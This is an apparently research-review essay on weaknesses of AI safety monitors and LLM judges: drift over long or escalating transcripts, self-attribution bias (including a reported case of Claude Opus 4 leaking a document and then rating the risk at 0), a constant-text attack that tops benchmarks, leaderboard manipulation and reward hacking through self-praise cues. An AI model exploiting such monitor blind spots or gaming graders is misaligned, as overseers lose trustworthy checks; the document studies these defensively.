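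The simplest fixed limit does well in practice. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, used an external model to score an output for safety as it unfolded, and raised an alarm the first time the score fell below a single threshold. They chose the threshold from examples already known to be safe. If it flags k of n safe examples, one of their two methods requires

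(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the tolerated rate of false alarms. With 99 safe examples and a tolerance of 5%, the threshold may flag at most four of them.

Schirmer and colleagues compared the single threshold with a more elaborate method that learns how scores usually behave at each step and accumulates evidence over the sequence. Neither method caught more failures on every dataset, but the single threshold caught them earlier, about halfway through a wrong solution in the mathematics test. In conversations where people tried to provoke harmful replies, every monitor caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe cases. The researchers attribute this result to the scoring model, which was not trained for the task.

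A monitor's standard can change even when its threshold is fixed. In the conversation test, the scoring model read everything up to the current turn before it gave a score. If earlier turns make the model more lenient, its scores will shift while the threshold stays the same. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that scores may depend systematically on position in the sequence, and that their threshold does not account for this.

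In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) studied conversations that gradually become unsafe as a whole even though every turn scores below the alarm threshold. Their system tracks how far the conversation has moved from the user's opening request (a fixed reference point), how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the assistant is refusing less often.

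A simple weighted sum of the three signals performed poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.60 on the paper's own synthetic conversations. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A small network trained on such signals did much better, reaching 0.919 on 972 real three-turn conversations, 750 of which escalated gradually. Two ordinary safety classifiers that read the whole conversation, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, reached 0.695 and 0.997 respectively.

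The last figure counts against the toy example, because Qwen3Guard has no special mechanism for tracking drift. However, the escalating conversations came from a collection of deliberate attacks and the safe ones from ordinary chats, so a classifier could separate them by topic without detecting escalation. Three turns also leave little time for a reference to shift.

Qwen3Guard did far worse when the topic gave no sign of wrongdoing. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) contains 1,000 sequences of actions in fields such as university admissions, contracts and politics. Half of them lead to an unethical act, and the monitor sees only the steps before it. In one example, a committee publishes its criteria, revises the weights in its scoring rubric and discusses how applicants fit with particular professors, to prepare for admitting candidates it has already chosen. When GPT-4o rated the steps one at a time,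 it judged those in the unethical sequences to be about as innocent as the others.

The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged sequences that were unethical with the share of unethical sequences that the monitor flagged. Human annotators averaged 0.907, after the researchers removed those who scored below 0.3. Gemma3-27B, a general-purpose model, scored 0.839, but three sizes of Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, scored between 0.175 and 0.261. Half the sequences are unethical, so a monitor that flagged every sequence would score 0.667. The Qwen3Guard models must therefore have missed most of the unethical ones.

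Turning on a model's reasoning mode usually lowered its F1 score, by 0.208 for the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Reasoning may have made the models less likely to flag without worsening their judgment, since a monitor can raise its F1 score by flagging freely. Without reasoning, the smallest Qwen3 scored exactly 0.667 in every field, which is what it would get by flagging everything.

Gemma's score shows that a model can recognize where a series of small steps is heading when it reads them together. The benchmark does not show whether a monitor that scores each step as it happens would do the same or would get used to the earlier steps.

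### Long transcripts

A long transcript can make a monitor less reliable even when nothing in it escalates. Martin and Roger, in *Classifier Context Rot*, found that Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed dangerous actions by a coding agent 2 to 30 times as often when the actions followed 800,000 tokens of harmless work as when they didn't. Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier tests of monitors rarely went beyond 100,000, so they probably overestimated how well monitors perform. More reasoning usually helped, and periodic reminders helped with obvious dangers but not with subtler ones.

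Much shorter texts have a similar effect on smaller models. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, placed toxic and hateful sentences in prompts of 600 to 6,000 tokens. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral detected a smaller share of these sentences as the prompts got longer, and detected the ones at the beginning more reliably. The models did best when a quarter of the text was harmful and worse when the share was very low or as high as half. A reference point that shifts with the surrounding text would explain the decline at high shares, because harmful sentences would then seem normal, but not the decline at low shares.

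Longer sessions don't make every monitor less accurate. Xu also had seven models compare two runs of the same agent session, with an explicit rule for what to compare, and varied the length from 2 to 64 turns. Two of the models lost up to 39 points of accuracy as the sessions grew, while the other five held steady or improved. Average accuracy fell smoothly, although no individual model followed that pattern.

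These results measure how well a monitor finds something in a long text. They don't test whether its standard shifts, which has so far only been inferred. A direct test would show a monitor the same final action alone, after a gradual escalation, and after an equally long run of harmless steps. If the monitor scored the action lower after the escalation than after the harmless steps, the escalation itself must have shifted the standard. *Classifier Context Rot* compares the action alone with the action after harmless steps, and Martin and Roger list harm spread over many steps as future work.

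The best indirect evidence is the contrast effect in batches. A monitor with the same bias would rate a risky action as milder after other risky actions. Temkit's finding that 50 earlier turns shifted verdicts no more than five did is compatible with this, because the toy monitor behaves the same way when the history stays at one level. Its reference moves 97% of the way to that level in five steps, so another 45 would hardly matter. The finding does count against the idea that bias simply builds up with every turn.

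### An agent's verdict on its own actions

A monitor's standard can also depend on whose action it believes it is judging. Many coding agents review their own changes before asking for approval, and it is cheaper to put the question at the end of the same conversation than to start a new one. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested what this does to the verdict. They had ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, rate actions in three formats:

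- in a fresh context, where the action appears in the user's message
- in the same turn, where the model produces the action and rates it in one response
- after a previous turn, where the action stands in the model's own earlier message and the user then asks for a rating

In the coding test, a model wrote a patch for a real software problem and rated how likely it was to be correct. The software's own tests then showed whether the patch worked. The ratings separated working from failing patches with an AUROC of 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a fresh context, 0.92 when it had written the patch in a previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. Given a random working patch and a random failing one, the fresh-context ratings would rank the failing patch higher about 1% of the time, compared with about 11% for the same-turn ratings.

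The models' ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, and no change to the pass mark can undo that. If a judge instead added one point to every rating, the order of the ratings would not change, so its AUROC would stay the same and a developer could correct for the shift by raising the pass mark.

In a second coding test, the researchers planted code comments that encouraged unsafe practices and kept the patches in which the model followed them. In one setting, the monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it judged the patch as its own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 after it had leaked the document. Large reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

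Telling the model who wrote the patch made little difference. In a fresh context, a given model's average scores typically stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale, whether the researchers said that the model had written the patch, said that another model had, or said nothing about who wrote it. The large effect appeared when the patch was in the model's own turn and the model had actually written it. This experiment therefore gives no reason to expect that a developer could remove the bias by describing the patch as somebody else's while leaving it in the model's own turn.

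Khullar and colleagues found that letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before rating the risk of code did not consistently change its bias either.

For people who test monitors, the most important finding is that fixed examples did not reveal the problem. Developers usually test a monitor on a stored set of actions produced by people or other models. When the researchers put patches of this kind into the monitor's earlier turn, as though it had written them, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. Part of the contrast with self-written patches may come from a change of monitor, because the plotted example has GPT-5 rating its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's. But when every model also rated every other model's patches, the inflated ratings occurred mostly where a model rated its own. A developer who set an alarm threshold using stored examples would therefore overestimate how much the monitor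 catches in use.

The pattern was less consistent outside coding. Fixed examples revealed the bias in 200 computer-use scenarios, such as scam emails and fake virus warnings, but on fixed essays about ethical dilemmas, the direction of the shift varied by model. Attribution was also not the only difference between formats in the computer-use tests, because the fresh-context question concerned an action the model might take, while the other formats concerned one it had taken. The researchers excluded cases in which a model refused to accept that it had done something harmful, and it may have judged most severely in those cases.

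Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to the way people defend a course of action because they began it, but they do not identify its cause inside the models. They tested only short exchanges, not long sessions in which an agent reviews itself at every step. In such sessions, it is reasonable to expect the agent to excuse each step and then build on it, which would combine this bias with a shifting reference point.

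### The wording of the question

The person who writes a monitor's instructions also frames its task. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 judges the same question in a positive and a negative form, such as whether a text is toxic and whether it is non-toxic. A judge that gives the same answer to both contradicts itself. The four tasks were judging truthfulness, toxicity, grammar, and whether a reply gave real help with a prohibited goal (jailbreak detection).

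| Judge | Contradictions, average of four tasks | Contradictions, jailbreak detection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5.8% | 10.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.0% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.5% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.3% | 80.1% |

Answering by coin toss would produce contradictions half the time, so the two smallest models in the table did worse than chance. Larger models did not always do better. Qwen 2.5 14B did worse on average than the 7B version because it contradicted itself on 71% of the toxicity questions.

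Llama models tended to say yes and OpenAI's models tended to say no, whatever the question. A safety monitor that leans towards no will let more replies through if asked whether a reply gives harmful help, but flag more if asked whether the reply avoids giving it. An operator could therefore make a system look safer by choosing how to word the question, though the lean was at most about 2.5 percentage points with the larger judges.

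Hwang and colleagues did not repeat identical prompts, so some of the contradictions may be chance, particularly for the reasoning models, whose randomness users cannot switch off. Others may come from misreading a negative rather than favouring one verdict. *JudgeSense* (2026) accounts for chance by comparing 25 judges' agreement on reworded prompts with their own agreement on repeated ones. Rewording still reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task with ordered scores and 0.057 on the next most affected, so judges seem to depend more on wording when giving a grade than when picking a category.

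### Stated consequences and asserted verdicts

Instructions can also tell a monitor what will happen to the model it is judging. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) collected 1,520 responses, from plainly safe to plainly harmful, and had three judges label each one safe or unsafe under four conditions, for 18,240 judgments in total. One condition added no context. The other three added a notice that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

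The largest shift on the two safety datasets came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It labelled 33.1% of subtly harmful responses unsafe with no added context and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release. The researchers had expected this notice to make judges stricter, since a mistake would affect more people.

The typical shift is much smaller. The paper reports an average shift of about 3 percentage points towards leniency over the two datasets, HarmBench and WildGuard, but its detailed results average 2.7 points on HarmBench and only 0.5 on WildGuard. Verdicts became more lenient in 46 of the 72 combinations of judge, dataset, response type and notice, became stricter in 16 and did not change in 10. On a third dataset of general questions, all three judges labelled refusals unsafe more often after every notice.

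The consequences also may not have caused the shift. The prompt without a notice was a single sentence, and no condition added an equally long notice about something irrelevant. The promise of release and the threat of shutdown moved judges in the same direction, which would also happen if any announcement of an important safety evaluation had this effect. DeepSeek-R1 ran with some randomness and received each prompt only once, so part of its 9.8-point shift may be chance.

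Gupta and colleagues then searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences. They found none in 4,560 judgments, and conclude that reading a judge's reasoning cannot reveal this bias. The search may have been faulty, however, because its terms include "consequence" and "production", which should turn up occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. If the result holds, an operator would have to compare verdicts with and without the notice to find the bias.

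*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI agents that judge other agents by inspecting records of their work. Telling these judges that a certain kind of failure was present influenced their verdicts far more than instructing them to check for it. The claim had the most influence when it seemed to come from an expert in the field and the least, though still a substantial amount, when it seemed to come from an earlier AI judge. An operator who wants a monitor to look for a particular problem should therefore ask whether the problem is there, without suggesting the answer.

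The claim had about half as much influence in the middle of the agent's record as in the judge's instructions or in a final message from the user. This is somewhat reassuring for monitoring, because a monitored agent can usually write only in the record. On four of the five datasets, a false claim of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false claim of success did.

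## Benchmarks and leaderboards

A monitor's verdict usually determines what happens to one action, while a benchmark averages hundreds of verdicts into a score, and a leaderboard ranks models by their scores. Any consistent bias in the verdicts therefore carries over into the ranks. A model's rank also depends on things the judge never sees, such as which other models are on the leaderboard.

### From a verdict to a rank

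AlpacaEval 2.0 is a typical chatbot benchmark. The model under test answers 805 instructions, and a judge compares each answer with a baseline model's answer to the same instruction. The tested model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. According to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* page, GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline model and the judge, and the software randomizes the order of the two answers.

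Comparing every model with a single baseline model saves money. With 22 models, using one as the baseline takes 21 comparisons per question, while comparing every pair takes 231. Pointwise scoring is also cheap, but it may separate models poorly. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the human-voted leaderboard Chatbot Arena, calculated that MT-Bench's pointwise scores distinguished only 22.6% of pairs of leading models with 95% confidence, compared with 87.4% for Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses a baseline model. MT-Bench also has far fewer questions, so the format is not the only reason for the gap.

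An operator can change a model's rank without altering any answers, by changing the layout of the answers, the baseline model, the pool of competitors or the judge. The layout does the least harm when every competitor faces the same baseline. If the software always showed the baseline's answer first, every competitor would lose the same b in the log-odds model. With b at 0.4, a competitor that deserves 50% against the baseline would score 40%. The competitors would keep their order, but a vendor that advertised its win rate against a famous baseline would understate it by ten points. The order is guaranteed only if b is the same for every competitor, which does not seem to hold for judges such as Perplexity Decider.

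### Test data with the right answer in one place

The order of the answers matters more when the benchmark tests the judge itself. Developers often choose a judge by giving it pairs in which one answer is clearly better and counting how often it picks that answer. If the better answer always comes first, a judge that always picks the first answer scores 100%, though it would score about 50% if the order were shuffled.

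CALM, a benchmark of judge biases that Ye and colleagues published in 2025, had this fault, so Lukassen and colleagues shuffled its pairs. The original layout would have shifted each judge's accuracy by about half the effect they measured in their swap test. It would have raised accuracy by about 20 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowered it by about 9 points for Tev1, and changed it by at most about 4 points in either direction for the five LLM judges from 2026.

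A fixed layout can also distort measurements of other biases. In many of CALM's tests, a cue such as a fake citation is added to the worse answer, and the researcher counts how many verdicts change. If the better answer always comes first, a judge that favours the first position gives that answer an advantage of q + b instead of q. The cue then has to overcome both, so the judge looks more resistant to fake citations than it is. A judge that favours the second position looks less resistant than it is.

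RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs with one chosen and one rejected answer, has a similar trap. Norman and colleagues report that the standard software for loading the data into LLM judges puts every chosen answer in position A, although the benchmark's official script shuffles them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement between the judge and the correct labels, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each label occurs. If the correct label is always A and the judge answers "A" on a share a of the pairs, the observed agreement is a. The agreement expected by chance is a × 1 + (1 − a) × 0, which is also a, so kappa is zero however accurate the judge is.

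With shuffled answers, kappa ranged from 0.616 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.898 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Norman and colleagues had wrongly predicted that RewardBench would be useless for comparing LLM judges, with no kappa above 0.05. A developer who sees a kappa of zero for every judge can tell that something is wrong, but can't tell this from inflated accuracy.

### A constant answer at the top

Shuffling the order of the answers fixes a faulty layout, but it cannot stop an answer that wins in either position. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model", a program that returns the same irrelevant text for every question. GPT-4-1106-Preview, a model from November 2023, judged it on three benchmarks.

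| Benchmark | Format | Questions | Best verified model at the time | Null model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Pairwise, against GPT-4-1106-Preview | 805 | 57.5% | 86.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | Pairwise, against GPT-4-0314 | 500 | 82.6 | 83.0 |
| MT-Bench | Pointwise, 1 to 10 | 80 | 8.96 | 9.55 |

The text worked by confusing the judge about the evaluation template, the standard form that the software pastes the answers into. Constant answers that tried to persuade the judge only by praising themselves won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. The attack therefore has more in common with prompt injection than with anchoring or order effects. Position bias helped in one of the two layouts, but Zheng and colleagues designed the text to win in both, so a swap test would have shown a stable preference for a worthless answer.

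The AlpacaEval figure is a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for judges' preference for long answers. The null model's text was short, so the adjustment raised its score from 76.9% to 86.5%, and correcting for length bias made a different weakness easier to exploit.

Keeping the benchmark's questions secret would not have helped, because the researchers developed the text on a different, public set. They also tested two defenses, and both failed. To simulate keeping the template secret, they developed the text on reworded templates, and it still reached a 92.1% win rate on the real one with Llama-3-8B as the judge. A filter for improbable-looking text let through a version that had reached a 76.8% win rate with the GPT-4 judge.

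AlpacaEval seems to have changed little afterwards. According to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide by the software company Klu, the official leaderboard has not been updated since December 27, 2024. The null model still has the highest score on it and is labeled "adversarial". The maintainers added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025, but its scores are not comparable with the published ones. Klu mentions no defense aimed at constant answers. Arena-Hard-Auto now has a second version with 750 prompts, but new prompts alone would not stop a text that never depended on the old ones. The 2024 scores do not show how a 2026 judge would score such a text.

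### Very strong and very weak baselines

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* that two kinds of model make poor baselines for comparing others: the best model available, used as a gold standard, and a weak one that every other model should beat. They had five open-weight judges compare the answers of 22 models, pair by pair, on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. They then treated each model in turn as the baseline and ranked all the models using only the comparisons with that baseline.

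Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings match. It is 1 when they agree on every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, as the baseline, τ between the resulting ranking and the ranking from all comparisons was 0.957. With o3, the strongest model in the pool, as the baseline, it was 0.818. Out of 231 pairs of models, about 5 were in a different order with Gemma as the baseline and about 21 with o3. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, was almost as bad a baseline as o3.

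A very strong baseline makes many prompts useless for ranking the other models. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so comparing those models with o3 doesn't show which of them is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a comparison informative if two models get different verdicts against the baseline. The informative share was 45% with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest share among the 22 baselines.

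These shares determine how many prompts a benchmark needs. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs 617 informative prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model beats another on 55% of them. Dividing by the informative share gives a total of 1,012 prompts with o3 Mini as the baseline and 1,372 with o3, so 750 prompts are too few even with o3 Mini, the better baseline.

The Bradley-Terry model supports the same advice. If two similar models each win a share p of their comparisons against the baseline, the number of prompts needed to separate them is proportional to 1 / (p(1 − p)). A win rate of 5% or 95% therefore requires about five times as many prompts as a win rate of 50%. The first version of AlpacaEval used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as its baseline, and GPT-4 won 95.3% of its comparisons against it.

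Agreement with people also depended on the baseline. Measured against the Chatbot Arena ranking, the gap in τ between the best and worst baselines was 0.181 to 0.305, depending on the judge. The gap between the best and worst judges was 0.181 when all pairs were compared. Comparing these gaps exaggerates the baseline's importance, because there were 22 baselines and only five judges, and the gap between extremes tends to grow with the number of options. Standard deviations are a fairer measure and are about equal, at 0.057 across the baselines with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and about 0.07 across the judges.

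Luck must also account for some of the spread between baselines. With GPT-OSS 20B as the judge, the best baseline reached a τ of 0.505 with the human ranking, higher than the 0.419 from comparing all pairs. A single baseline should not beat the full set of comparisons it approximates unless its errors happen to bring its ranking closer to the human one.

As better models join a leaderboard, a baseline that started in the middle falls towards the bottom and separates the leaders less and less well, so the operator has to replace it. In the study, ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative baselines in advance. The study measures ranking accuracy, but does not test how far an operator could improve a chosen model's standing by trying several baselines and publishing the most flattering result.

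### A different judge, a different ranking

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested how the choice of judge affects rankings, using newer models. They took 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes on nine systems and had five judges compare the same pairs of answers in both orders. A system won only if the judge chose it both times, and any other result counted as a tie. This rule removes most of the advantage a system would get from always appearing in the same position, but the judges still ranked the systems differently.

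| Judge | Same outcome in both orders | Kendall's τ with the human ranking | Pairs of systems ordered differently from people (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 0.889 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.8% | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.6% | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 0.167 | 15 |

Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim predicted a median τ above 0.8, but it was 0.667. Opus 5.5 was the most consistent judge when the answers were swapped, but its ranking matched the voters' less closely than that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model. A judge that passes a swap test therefore may not rank systems as people do. A high τ does not show that the judge is right either, since the voters may have judged poorly.

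The table covers only nine systems, so it gives a rough picture. Each judge's τ was within the range that random errors could produce at its rate of agreement with the voters. Individual pairs of systems give firmer evidence. On the 23 pairs where people clearly preferred one system, Haiku and Flash-Lite each reached the same conclusion as the voters 22 times. Luna reached a statistically significant conclusion on 14 pairs and agreed with the voters on 7 of them. On 16 of the 23 pairs, Luna did not reliably reproduce the voters' preference at any sample size up to 100 verdicts.

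Favoritism may explain some of the differences. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favored their own providers' systems more than the voters did, Haiku favored its own provider's systems less, and Luna favored Anthropic's systems much more. A company that publishes a comparison could choose a judge that favors its product, and readers would see only that a reputable model did the judging.

A judge's ranking can vary widely between benchmarks, so a single benchmark is not enough to choose one. When Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench.

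### Adding competitors

A vendor that controls neither the judge nor the baseline may still be able to add models to the leaderboard. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Leaderboard Hacking*, using data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site's ranking software fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes (LMArena, *Arena-Rank*).

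That model gives every competitor a single strength, but real competitors can do unusually well against one rival and badly against another. If every pair meets equally often, the ranking follows each competitor's average win rate against the rest of the pool. Suppose A wins 45% of its comparisons with B. If they are the only two in the pool, B ranks first. Then C joins, and A beats it 70% of the time while B beats it 55% of the time. A's average becomes 57.5% and B's stays at 55%, so A ranks first although it still loses to B more often than it wins. With ten copies of C, A's average rises to about 68% and B's doesn't change.

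Adding copies manipulates the set of comparisons without changing any vote between A and B or how a judge perceives them. It therefore works whether the verdicts come from people or a model, even if every verdict is fair. The decoy effect, by contrast, changes the judge's choice.

Fleisig and colleagues used more than 100,000 votes on 55 models. For each model, they found the competitor whose copies would help it most, added ten copies of that competitor and recalculated the ranking. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, but gains of one to seven places were more typical. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were easier to move, because a small rise in score carried them past several others.

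The simulation assumed that each copy would get the same results as the original. A real provider would have to get ten near-identical models accepted and wait for people to vote on them. But the provider could also combine the method with others. When the researchers also added votes on prompts that suited the target, such as those in a language it handled unusually well, the largest gain was 45 places.

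Rankings may already contain a weaker, unintended version of this effect. Including or excluding one family of models, such as all the Claude models, moved other models by up to four places. Removing an equal number of random votes reproduced only part of that movement. Fleisig and colleagues also tried giving more weight to wins by strong models. This cut the largest gain produced by copies from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

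### Demonstrations and real cases

The most dramatic results come from researchers who set out to expose a weakness. The null model appears on a real leaderboard, but it is clearly labeled as a null model. Fleisig and colleagues used only stored votes and, for ethical reasons, did not try to change live rankings. They expect the number of manipulated votes or models needed to grow roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard, and LMArena's main text ranking has more than five million votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* likewise used an offline copy of Chatbot Arena to show that about a thousand votes could change the ranking if the site had no bot protection or other defenses.

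Evidence about real competitors is more ambiguous. Singh and colleagues (2025), cited by Fleisig and colleagues, argue that testing before release and uneven access to data gave some providers an advantage on LMArena. The extent of the problem is in dispute. In April 2025, LMArena said it was changing its leaderboard policies to prevent further "confusion", in a statement that Willison (2025) quoted in a post about Meta and its Llama models. Neither case shows that anyone deliberately exploited answer order, a baseline model or copied competitors.

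## What reward models pass on to the models they train

When a judge's verdicts serve as training rewards, its biases can change the model being trained, whereas bias in a leaderboard only makes the results less accurate. Whether a bias changes the model depends less on its size than on whether the model can control what triggers it.

### How a judgment becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning researchers call the model in training the policy. In the simplest setup that Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe, the whole answer earns a single reward after its last token. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, has the policy write several answers to the same prompt and turns each reward r into an advantage:

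advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The rewards can come from several kinds of evaluator.

| Evaluator | How it rewards an answer | What order can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Scores the answer alone | No order of candidates exists |
| Pairwise judge | Share of comparisons the answer wins | Which of two answers comes first |
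| Rubric grader | Weighted share of criteria the answer meets | Order of the criteria and of the score options |
| Best-of-N selection | Software keeps the top-scoring of N answers | Candidate order, but only if the evaluator sees candidates together |

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the pairwise design in one experiment. The judge compared the policy's answers to a prompt with one another, and an answer's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. For rubrics, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, give the usual formula:

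R = Σ w_j g_j / (sum of the positive weights)

Here g_j is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the criterion's weight, which is negative for faults.

Only an evaluator that sees two or more candidates can have candidate-position bias. Lukassen and colleagues left reward models out of their study because five of the nine kinds of bias it covers involve the order of the answers or refer to them by label. A scalar reward model can still acquire position bias indirectly if its training pairs were labelled by a biased pairwise judge.

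### Position averages out, a written cue does not

Suppose the reward is a sum of three parts:

r = q + b·s + c·f

The quality of the answer is q. The position s is +1 if the answer comes first and −1 if second, and b is the judge's position bias, here in units of reward instead of log-odds. The value of f is 1 if the answer contains a cue, such as a sentence that praises the answer, and 0 if not, and c is what the cue adds to the reward.

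The average training update is

E[r × ∇log π(y)]

where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes answer y, and ∇log π(y) is the change in the policy's parameters that would make y more likely. If the software tosses a coin for the position, s averages zero and has nothing to do with the answer. The position part of the update is then b × E[s] × E[∇log π(y)], which is zero. The cue part works out as

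E[c·f × ∇log π(y)] = c × ∇P(the answer contains the cue)

so every update pushes the policy towards writing the cue more often, with a force proportional to c.

For example, suppose an honest answer has a quality of 0.6 and a worse, self-praising answer has a quality of 0.5. Position adds or subtracts 0.3 from an answer's score, and self-praise adds 0.2. Position has the larger effect in any single comparison, and a swap test would reveal it immediately. Over thousands of comparisons, the position effect averages out, so the honest answer averages 0.6 and the self-praising one 0.7, and the policy learns to praise its own answers.

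A cue can have this effect without being dishonest. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90.2% of the rubric's weight was for things the answer should mention. Answers therefore scored higher for mentioning more things, including stock advice to consult a doctor. The rubric grader preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%.

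Random position still adds noise to the rewards. If the answers in a GRPO group differ in quality with a standard deviation of 0.2, and position randomly adds or subtracts 0.2, the standard deviation of the rewards rises to about 0.28. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so the advantage a better answer gets for its quality shrinks by about 29%. More samples can make up for this.

Some developers reward a policy for beating a fixed baseline model and may always put the policy's answer first. If the judge favors the first answer, the reported win rate is too high from the start of training, but the policy learns nothing from the excess. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so E[∇log π(y)] is zero, and a bonus added equally to every answer drops out of the average update. GRPO removes the bonus exactly from each update by subtracting the group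 mean.

The same algebra shows why a cue can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. If the policy writes the cue with probability p and a single parameter controls its log-odds, the push on that parameter is c × p(1 − p). The push is about 0.001c at p = 0.1% and 0.25c at p = 50%, which is 250 times stronger. A cue that the policy never writes earns no reward, so it cannot spread.

Best-of-N selection favors cues in the same way, without any training. If 5% of a model's answers contain a cue that the reward model always prefers, the answer selected from 16 samples contains it 56% of the time. Developers who then train the model on the selected answers teach it to use the cue.

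### When position does teach something

The argument assumes that the three parts of the reward simply add up. In real judges it is closer to the truth that their effects on the log-odds add up. With q and b now in log-odds, a first-placed answer wins with probability σ(q + b) and a second-placed one with σ(q − b). Averaged over both places, the reward still rises with quality, but more slowly. For two nearly equal answers, the share of the signal that survives is

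4 × σ(b) × (1 − σ(b))

At b = 0.4 this is 96%, at b = 2 it is 42%, and at b = 4.7, Claude Haiku 4.5's bias on news summaries, it is under 4%. A strong position bias can therefore leave a policy with very little to learn from, even when the order is random. The policy also learns little if its answer is always in the favored position, because nearly every answer then wins and the rewards in a group are almost identical.

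The order of the answers also has to be independent of the answers themselves. If the software shows answers in the order the policy finishes writing them, short answers tend to come first. A judge that favors the first answer will then tend to give short answers higher rewards, and the policy can learn to be brief even though the judge has no preference about length. Setting the order by a coin toss for each comparison removes this problem.

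A cue may also work only in one position, for instance because the judge reads it before the other answer. Randomizing the order of the answers then halves the cue's average reward but does not eliminate it.

### The order of the rubric

Rubric graders score one answer at a time, but the order of the rubric can still affect which answer scores highest. Xu and colleagues tested this with six open-weight judges on four datasets. MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench each have 80 questions with answers from four chatbots. The other two datasets, 96 stories from the HANNA collection and 400 news summaries from SummEval, include human ratings.

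To separate a judge's preference for a position in the list from its preference for a score, the researchers listed the five score options in ten orders: the five rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 and the five rotations of 5-4-3-2-1. Each score appears in each position twice, so a judge that ignores order chooses each position 20% of the time. In a second test, the judge scored several criteria, such as coherence and fluency, in one call, and the researchers rotated the order of the criteria instead.

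| Judge | Chose first option (SummEval) | Chose last option (SummEval) | Largest shift from order of criteria (5-point scale) | Prompts with a different top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 0.39 | 15–41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 0.54 | 21–38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 0.80 | 16–38% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 0.79 | 16–26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 0.68 | 19–36% |
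| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 0.61 | 18–33% |

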